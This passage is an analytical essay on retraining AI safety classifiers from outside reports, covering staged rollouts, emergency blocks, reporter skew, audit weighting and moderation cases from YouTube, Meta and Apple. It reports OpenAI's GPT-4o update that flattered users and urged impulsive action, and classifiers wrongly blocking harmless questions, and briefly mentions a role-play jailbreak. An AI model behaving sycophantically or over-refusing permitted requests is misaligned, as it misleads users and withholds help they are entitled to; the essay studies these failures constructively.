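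The security company CrowdStrike learned a similar lesson in July 2024, when a routine update meant to gather data on new threats crashed Windows computers (CrowdStrike, 2024). TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the company then promised to send updates to a small group first and to test its rollbacks. Both failures were obvious, and Cloudflare's automated alerts led it to declare an incident within three minutes. A classifier that blocks every question about pesticides and health is harder to notice, because nothing crashes and the company's dashboards will look normal unless it monitors those questions specifically.

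If a retrained safety classifier fails, the old one should take over. When a settings file is corrupt, Cloudflare plans to return to a known good version or let traffic through unscored, but the second option would leave an AI system without the classifier's protection.

### When the fix is urgent

These checks delay a repair while attackers may be using the reported flaw. The first four tests add little delay, since Anthropic needed only an hour or two to evaluate the classifier in its synthetic expansion test. Even in an emergency, a company nearly always has time to run them on sets it has prepared in advance. The silent trial and the stages take days, so the company may have to shorten those.

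A temporary, narrow block can give developers time to test the retrained classifier. It should match the reported method as closely as possible, send matching requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them, and expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. For the association's role-playing trick, it could look for the distinctive instructions that set up the role. Attackers will find a new wording, perhaps within days, but by then the retrained classifier may be ready.

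The block also needs a quick test on harmless traffic, because even a short rule can block many legitimate requests. Blocking the phrase "fix this code" after Amazon's report would have been simple, but it would have disrupted ordinary programming work. An emergency rule for that technique would have needed further conditions, such as the code having a serious known flaw and the user then asking for a script that exploits it.

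Another stopgap is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives in the company's own app. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt while it worked on a training fix for later models. Such a patch is quick to apply and remove, but it doesn't reach products that other developers build on the model, because those developers write their own system prompts.

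In the worst cases, such as an attack in progress on a power grid, it may be right to release the new classifier to everyone at once. The company can then run the old classifier silently beside the new one for the next few days. By checking where the two disagree, the company can see which requests the emergency version has started to block and begin to correct it.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

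In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had passed most of its tests. Although GPT-4o is not a classifier, the case is relevant because outside feedback used in training changed a product in a way its developer did not intend. This happened without an attacker, as ordinary users had given honest ratings.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change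 had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so the new signal probably pushed the model towards agreeing. The released version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the experts' impressions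 and released the update.

The A/B test was unlikely to reveal a problem with the training, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery in training, they will also reward it in the test. A company that retrains a classifier on one group's reports makes the same mistake if it judges the result by that group's later reports or satisfaction. In the poisoning experiments, a general knowledge test was also a poor check, because scores hardly changed.

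OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the new version clearly had a problem, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A slower release with a stop condition for sycophancy might have spared most of them, but only if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy.

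Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had a written rule but no release test for it. The equivalent for a classifier would be a line in its constitution that permits a topic, such as first aid after contact with pesticides, but has no test prompts. Whoever adds a line should add test prompts for it at the same time.

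After its April update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or an expert's impression. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers and fuller release notes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Giving testers' impressions more weight is sensible, but an influential insider could also use the objection that "something feels off" to stop a change. The company could ask the tester for a few examples and use them to build a new test slice.

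### Why users should see blocks

Users do part of the testing after release, but only if they know when a classifier has intervened. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with one safeguard that would have hidden this from them. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as how to design the chips or systems for training them. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations.

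Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Here too, the overall average obscures the effect on a small group. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, about 30% of their requests would have received deliberately weakened answers.

AI researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the covert limits "secret sabotage" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. From that week, flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, as they already did in cybersecurity and biology, and developers using the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal.

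Anthropic had a real argument for keeping the safeguard invisible, which Willison (2026) reproduces from the company's statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. People can probe a visible safeguard by changing their wording until the block disappears, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false positives. A company spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. Because the safeguard is now visible, some harmless requests will fall back to the weaker model.

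That drawback seems worth accepting. An engineer who sees that a weaker model has answered can reword the question, ask somebody else or complain, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. With hidden weakening, nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the claim of very few false positives, because the people affected would not have known to report them. Outside testers would not have known which answers were weakened either. Vals AI could publish one score that included the weaker model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure because it could tell when Fable 5 had not answered.

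Visible blocks also give the company data it can't get any other way. According to the company's instructions, preserved in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, users can report a mistaken block by pressing thumbs-down, running a feedback command in its coding tool or filing an appeal form. The company says these reports help it tune the classifiers. Each report should record which version of the classifier made the decision. If complaints about pesticide questions jump after one release, the company can use its source records to find the reports that caused the change.

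A company can tell users that it has blocked something without giving attackers much help if it names only the general category, such as biology, and withholds the score and the exact rule. It can also act against accounts that repeatedly probe the classifier. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a similar approach in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. When a classifier suspects a cyberattack, Codex shows a notice and switches to a less capable model. Repeated flags can send all of an account's requests to that model. Developers have documented dozens of false positives on the tool's public forum. A security engineer whose honest work keeps triggering the classifier looks much like somebody probing it, so a person should review the case before the company restricts the whole account.

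## Correcting for the influence of powerful reporters

A retrained classifier can pass every test before release and still have reporter skew, meaning it reflects the priorities of whoever sent the most true reports. Some communities have no organisation to report for them, and almost all reporters are looking for harm that the classifier missed.

### Who reports and who doesn't

The number of reports is a poor measure of how common a problem is. Google Search received more than five billion copyright removal requests in 2025, about a third of all it has ever received. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, most of the surge came from a single sender, Link-Busters, and many of the reported addresses had never been in Google's index. An estimate of piracy based on those requests would largely reflect the activity of one firm's software.

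Other problems produce few reports, or reports that nobody at the company can read. In 2018, posts in Sinhala, Sri Lanka's most widely spoken language, fuelled anti-Muslim violence that reportedly killed three people. Local groups complained that Facebook had done little about the posts they reported. A consultancy that Facebook later hired found that the company had only two people to review material in Sinhala, according to APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. An AI company that gets no reports in Sinhala could easily conclude that its classifier works well in that language.

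*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) studies how nine American industries collect reports of accidents and near misses. Its example of wide coverage is pesticides. Farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals and most state governments all contribute reports, because pesticides harm people in many places and each group sees only some of the cases. A system that took reports only from manufacturers would miss most of these cases. Wei and Heim suggest opening several channels, each designed for one group likely to have relevant information. This costs more than a single form, because somebody has to staff every channel and merge duplicate reports.

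### Why unreported blocks lead to more blocking

When a classifier misses a dangerous answer, a reporter can copy the answer and send it in as evidence, and looking for such answers is often somebody's job. A person whose harmless question the classifier blocks has only the question to show, and will probably reword it or give up.

Differences in reporting rates can have a large effect on training. If 1,000 requests look alike to the classifier and 100 of them are harmful, an accurate classifier would give each a 10% chance of being harmful. But if one in ten harmful requests leads to a report and only one in 1,000 harmless requests does, the company will receive, on average, 10 reports of missed harm and 0.9 reports of wrongful blocks. A classifier trained only on those reports would put the chance of harm at 10/10.9, or about 92%, and would block requests of this kind at almost any threshold.

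Reporting multiplies the true odds of harm by the ratio of the two reporting rates. Here the true odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 100, so the odds in the training data are 100 to 9. Other training data will dilute the effect, but only harmless requests of the same kind will counteract it.

The error also tends to last. Once the classifier blocks these requests, reports of missed harm stop, which looks like success. The people it wrongly blocks report no more often than before, so the next round of reports gives the company little reason to loosen the rule.

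Companies do sometimes loosen their classifiers, as Anthropic did for both biology and cybersecurity within months of releasing Fable 5. But biologists and programmers are paying customers who complain in public and can explain exactly what they need, while a parent worried about a child's headaches is unlikely to do either.

### What vetting does to abuse on YouTube

Copyright holders also complain about what a system missed, and YouTube gives some of them far more power than others. Anyone can request a video's removal through its public webform. The Copyright Match Tool, which looks for copies, is open to creators in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme and to people who have already sent a valid removal request. Content ID is for film studios, record labels and others that can show they need it and have the staff to run it, according to YouTube. When a Content ID partner uploads a reference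 file, the system automatically claims any matching video, and the partner can then block the video, take its advertising revenue or just track it. Content ID partners and a few anti-piracy firms can also send removal requests through an Enterprise Webform.

YouTube published these figures for July to December 2023:

| Channel | Requests that YouTube judged abusive | Actions that uploaders contested |
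|---|---|---|
| Public webform | 6.17% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 1.5% |
| Content ID | no figure | 0.4% |

In 2025, YouTube again judged more than 6% of webform requests abusive, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools, and uploaders contested 9.9% of webform removals, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) describes people using AI to misuse legal notices, which may make open channels harder to run.

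Vetting seems to deter liars. YouTube knows who its partners are, and they could lose valuable access if they lie. Uploaders also contest fewer of the vetted requests, which suggests that the low abuse rates aren't only due to reviewers trusting familiar names.

But YouTube defines abuse as a deliberate and probably false claim to own the copyright. A company that owns an advertisement and wants to remove a video that quotes it to criticise the company doesn't meet that definition. YouTube counts such cases separately when it asks whether the company considered fair use and gets no adequate answer. These cases made up 0.42% of webform requests and 0.06% of requests from the Enterprise Webform. The abuse rate is therefore little evidence about honest owners who claim too much, who are the closest equivalent to a trade association with true but one-sided reports.

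Content ID has no published abuse rate. In 2025, 4,454 active rightsholders used it to make 2.5 billion claims, 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of these claims (0.51%) and won 67.42% of the disputes, so claimants dropped or abandoned about 8.7 million claims. By a rough calculation from the same figures, the public webform produced about 200,000 requests that were detected as abusive. Reversed claims and detected abuse are different measures, and some claimants simply fail to answer a dispute in time, but Content ID, the most restricted tool, had roughly 40 times as many reversals as the webform had detected abuses.

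The low dispute rate doesn't show that the undisputed claims were right. Rightsholders leave over 90% of claimed videos up and take the revenue, so many uploaders lose little by accepting a mistaken claim. The claimant also decides the first dispute. In the second half of 2023, 94% of uploaders who lost at that stage didn't appeal. More than half of the appeals in that period succeeded, as did three-quarters of those in 2025. If only one wrongly claimed uploader in ten files a dispute, about 3.5% of all claims are wrong. Critics have long read YouTube's figures as evidence of over-blocking, including in Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, written after uploaders had filed 3.7 million disputes in six months.

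So vetted access probably reduces lying but makes the remaining mistakes harder to see. YouTube could estimate how many there are by having independent lawyers check a random sample of undisputed claims. This check would matter because a single mistake can affect many people. A news channel once uploaded public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as a reference file, and the system made claims against everyone else who had used the footage, including NASA. A wrongly labelled report spreads in a similar way when it goes through synthetic expansion, but the people affected receive no notice.

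### Unequal service in Meta's Trusted Partner programme

Meta's programme has the opposite problem of reporters often having too little influence. It gives civil-society groups a separate channel for reporting urgent threats on Facebook and Instagram, and in early 2023 it had 465 partners in 122 countries. *Safety at Stake* (2023), by Internews, a media-support charity that is also a partner, drew on interviews and surveys with 24 partners. After the Russian invasion, Ukrainian partners usually got an answer within 24 to 72 hours, while similar reports about the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, could go unanswered for months. Internews itself once waited 232 days for a reply about posts inciting violence against LGBT people, and Meta then decided to leave the posts up.

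Outside Ukraine, the partners who got the best service knew someone at Meta and messaged that person on WhatsApp or Signal. Some contacts got Meta to reverse a refusal. When Meta announced layoffs, one partner considered writing to Mark Zuckerberg asking him to spare their contact.

Meta objected that such a small sample did not represent the programme. The objection is partly fair, because Internews recruited among organisations it knew. But Internews had little choice, since Meta keeps the list of partners secret and refused to tell the partners about the review.

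Meta also refused to give Internews its response times. It released some later, after the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its decisions, criticised the company for taking eight days to remove a video from Haiti that a partner had reported. The video showed a mob trying to reach a prisoner. Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel* (2025) gives a median response time of 1.02 days in the second quarter of 2022 and 0.87 days two years later. The share of cases resolved within five days rose from 69% to 81%, while the number of reported items quadrupled to more than 49,200.

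Those figures are consistent with the complaints. With a median of about a day, the slowest 19% of cases could still have involved very long waits, and one of Internews' interviewees had estimated that about 20% of reports took weeks or got no reply. Meta breaks the figures down by continent, grouping Ethiopia with the rest of Africa, so they can't show whether some countries still wait longest.

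Meta kept the programme when, in January 2025, it ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States and decided to wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations. The second change gives reporters more influence over what gets removed. Meta's *Human rights report* (2026) credits the programme with removing more than 60,000 items in 2025. Partners' warnings about the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo also led the company to activate its crisis procedures there.

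It is much less clear whether the service has become fairer. In May 2026 Meta announced 8,000 job cuts, some of them in the teams that deal with abuse, and APC cites reports that the company plans to hand 90% of content moderation to AI. SMEX, which runs a digital safety helpdesk in Lebanon, finds that platforms now respond more slowly to reports of online violence. DRF (2026), a Pakistani digital-rights group, complains that reports of abuse that resurfaces months or years later often get low priority, even when they come from trusted partners. These groups are describing platforms in general, and Meta's total for 2025 does not include response times that could confirm or refute their claims.

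An AI company could prevent some of this by requiring staff to log any private message about a flaw as an ordinary report, with a case number and the usual deadline. A well-connected reporter could still call a friend on staff, but the company would have a record of how much faster it acted on those calls.

### Apple's rule that two bodies must agree

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photos people uploaded to iCloud. An iPhone would turn each picture into a fingerprint, a short code that stays the same after small edits, and compare it with a list from child-safety organisations. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the pictures and report the account if they confirmed the matches.

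The list was vulnerable because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the picture behind it. A government could have added a protest poster, and phones would have searched for that too. Apple couldn't check the original images because they are illegal to possess. In its *Security Threat Model Review*, published about a week after the announcement, it instead promised to accept a fingerprint only if at least two child-safety organizations under different governments had listed it. To misuse the list, a government would have had to get the same image listed by a second organization that it didn't control.

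Requiring an image to appear on both bodies' lists protects well against false reports if the two work independently. If each wrongly lists 1% of harmless images, both will list only 0.01% of them. The protection disappears if they copy each other's lists, as child-safety hotlines commonly do to find more victims. The rule would also have excluded many genuine images. If each body independently knows half of the real material, only a quarter appears on both lists.

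Critics also objected that allied governments could cooperate, for example to look for terrorist propaganda. The rule was also only Apple's policy, and once hundreds of millions of phones could do the matching, a government could pass a law requiring a different list. More than 90 civil-society groups asked Apple to abandon the plan. Apple postponed it in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained, much as the critics had, that searching for one kind of content opens the door to searching for others. Since the system never ran, nobody knows how well the rule would have worked.

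Meta uses a similar idea in Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. Meta shows a note only when enough contributors who have usually disagreed in the past rate it helpful. Past disagreement may be better evidence of independence than different nationalities, since two pesticide associations in different countries would satisfy Apple's rule and still want the same questions blocked.

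For a safety classifier, the company should require a second sponsor only for permanent restrictions that depend on outside judgement. If the association wants a whole class of questions about its products blocked, a poison centre or a consumer group should have to agree that the danger is real. The company doesn't need a second sponsor to act on a jailbreak it can reproduce. The rule delays restrictions while a second body studies the question, and like the influence cap, it holds back specialists whose expertise no other reporter matches.

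### Measuring skew with a random audit

To measure reporter skew, the company needs to know how common each kind of misuse is when nobody chooses what to report. It can estimate this by drawing exchanges at random from its traffic, labelling them by its written rules and comparing the results with the reports it received. For each subject, the correction is:

weight = share of misuse in the audit ÷ share of reports

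Suppose the pesticide association sends 40 of every 100 confirmed reports about chemicals, and nobody else reports on pesticides. If the audit shows that pesticides account for only 10% of chemical misuse, each of the association's reports gets a weight of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, and every other report gets 0.90/0.60 = 1.5.

| Subject | Reports | Share of misuse in the audit | Weight of each report | Weighted total |
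|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | 40 | 10% | 0.25 | 10 |
| Other chemicals | 60 | 90% | 1.5 | 90 |

If the company normally generates 40 training examples from a report, it would now generate 10 from each of the association's reports and 60 from each of the others. The association can't get around this by sending more reports. If it sent 80 of 140, its share would rise to 57%, but its weight would fall to 0.175, so pesticides would still make up 10% of the total. The influence cap is still necessary because the association chooses which pesticide misuse the company hears about.

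A small audit gives unreliable weights. If one chemical request in 1,000 is misuse, a sample of 100,000 requests will contain about 100 cases of misuse. If ten of those concern pesticides, their true share of misuse could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, and the right weight anywhere from 0.12 to 0.44. Auditing a million requests would narrow the weight to between about 0.21 and 0.30, but reading them at a minute each would take almost 17,000 hours.

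The company can reduce the work by having a language model read the requests first, or by sampling unevenly. It might read one in 100 of the requests that its classifier found suspicious and one in 10,000 of the rest, then count each case from the second group 100 times as heavily. But the second group contains the harms the classifier missed most badly, and finding just one of them by chance can change the estimate greatly.

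Auditing also means reading the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, so the company should remove names first and limit who can see the sample. The auditors may also miss an attack written in a cipher or in a language they read poorly, and if they follow a badly written rule, they will reproduce its mistakes. Outside specialists should therefore relabel part of the sample without seeing the company's labels.

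### Where weights fail

Weighting can't help a community that sends no reports, because there is nothing to weight. It can also distort the classifier when a community sends very few. If 20% of misuse occurs in one language but only two of 1,000 reports do, the formula gives each of those two a weight of 100. Their accidental features would dominate what the classifier learned about that language, and a manipulator would gain the most influence by reporting in it. A maximum weight of perhaps three would limit this. To fill the rest of the gap, the company can have people who speak the language write new examples based on what the audit found.

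Rare catastrophic harms require an exception, because frequency alone is the wrong measure when a single success could kill thousands of people. Some pesticides are chemically related to nerve agents, and the association's chemists might be the first to notice a user asking how to turn one into the other. If one request in 10 million is like this, an audit of 100,000 requests has only a 1% chance of including any. The formula would give the chemists' report almost no weight, although it might be the most important one of the year.

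The difficulty is that reporters would learn to call everything catastrophic. An override should therefore require more than the reporter's word:

- the company has reproduced the answer, and weaker models and public sources don't provide equivalent help;
- a specialist with no ties to the reporter agrees that the answer could contribute to mass casualties;
- the new restriction covers the dangerous act and leaves the rest of the subject alone.

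On the public evidence, Amazon's report on Fable 5 would have failed the first test. A report about poisoning one person with weedkiller would fail the second, so it would keep its ordinary weight in training. The company should still act quickly against the user.

A wrongful block can be deadly too, for instance if it stops a doctor from finding out how to treat nerve-agent poisoning during an attack. As with missed harms, the company should grade wrongful blocks by severity and let the worst override the weights.

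### Finding wrongful blocks

A company can find wrongful blocks much more easily than missed harms, because it knows which requests it blocked. If the classifier flags 50,000 requests a day, a reviewer could read a random 1,000 of them at three minutes each in about 50 hours. If 600 turn out to be harmless, then probably between 57% and 63% of all flagged requests are harmless. The company can then sort the mistakes by subject and write harmless training examples for each subject. The shortage of such examples in report-driven retraining is therefore largely the company's choice.

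Complaints are still useful because users can explain why they asked. A request for the fatal dose of a farm chemical looks different once the user mentions being a vet. A security engineer may fear that complaining about a blocked request will draw attention to their account, so the company should allow complaints without an account name or through an outside body. The US addressed a similar problem in aviation by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect voluntary safety reports. As Wei and Heim explain, NASA can promise anonymity and has no power to punish. However, anonymous complaints are harder to verify and need the same checks as any other report.

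Appeals should go to someone who neither sent the original report nor trained the classifier, unlike a first dispute over a YouTube Content ID claim, which the claimant reviews. A successful appeal normally helps only the person who filed it, so the company could require a fresh test of the whole subject after, say, ten similar appeals succeed. Confident professionals will file most appeals, as they do most complaints, so the company still needs the random sample to hear from everyone else.

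### Equal grading and public records

The company should grade every report on the same severity scale, whoever sent it. The first person to grade a report should not see the reporter's name. A second person can then look at the name, since the reporter's expertise sometimes matters, and record whether knowing it changed the grade. This takes more staff time, and the company will have to run baseline tests for small groups that can't afford their own. Without that help, using the same scale for everyone would favour reporters with laboratories.

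Declared interests are easier to collect but harder to use. A reporter who admits to a pending lawsuit looks worse than one who hides it, so declarations should lead to a second opinion, never to automatic rejection. A reporter who makes a false declaration should lose fast-track access.

Companies have resisted publishing who asks them to remove which posts. The Oversight Board urged Meta to report how many government requests it receives to remove posts under its own rules, and what came of them. The Board also wanted figures by country and agency for requests about health misinformation during emergencies. Meta now publishes some figures for EU countries and Turkey, and selected cases from elsewhere. It describes both recommendations as partly implemented and has closed them. One of its arguments is that it removes content that breaks its rules "regardless of the source of the report".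 But a company that judges every report by the same rule can still enforce that rule mainly against the people powerful reporters choose to watch.

An AI company should publish how many reports each organisation sent, how many of them the company confirmed, their severity grades, and the resulting changes to the classifier. It should also publish the median response time and the time within which it answered 90% of reports, because some reporters may wait months even when the median is short. The company could combine small groups' figures by region to protect them from retaliation, since even anonymous figures may identify a group that is one of only a few in its country. It should name governments, companies and trade bodies individually.

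The pesticide association's entry might list 40 reports, 25 of them confirmed as attempted misuse and 15 relabelled as harmless, followed by one tightened rule and one loosened one. A poison centre that disagreed with the tightened rule would know what had changed and whose reports had prompted it.
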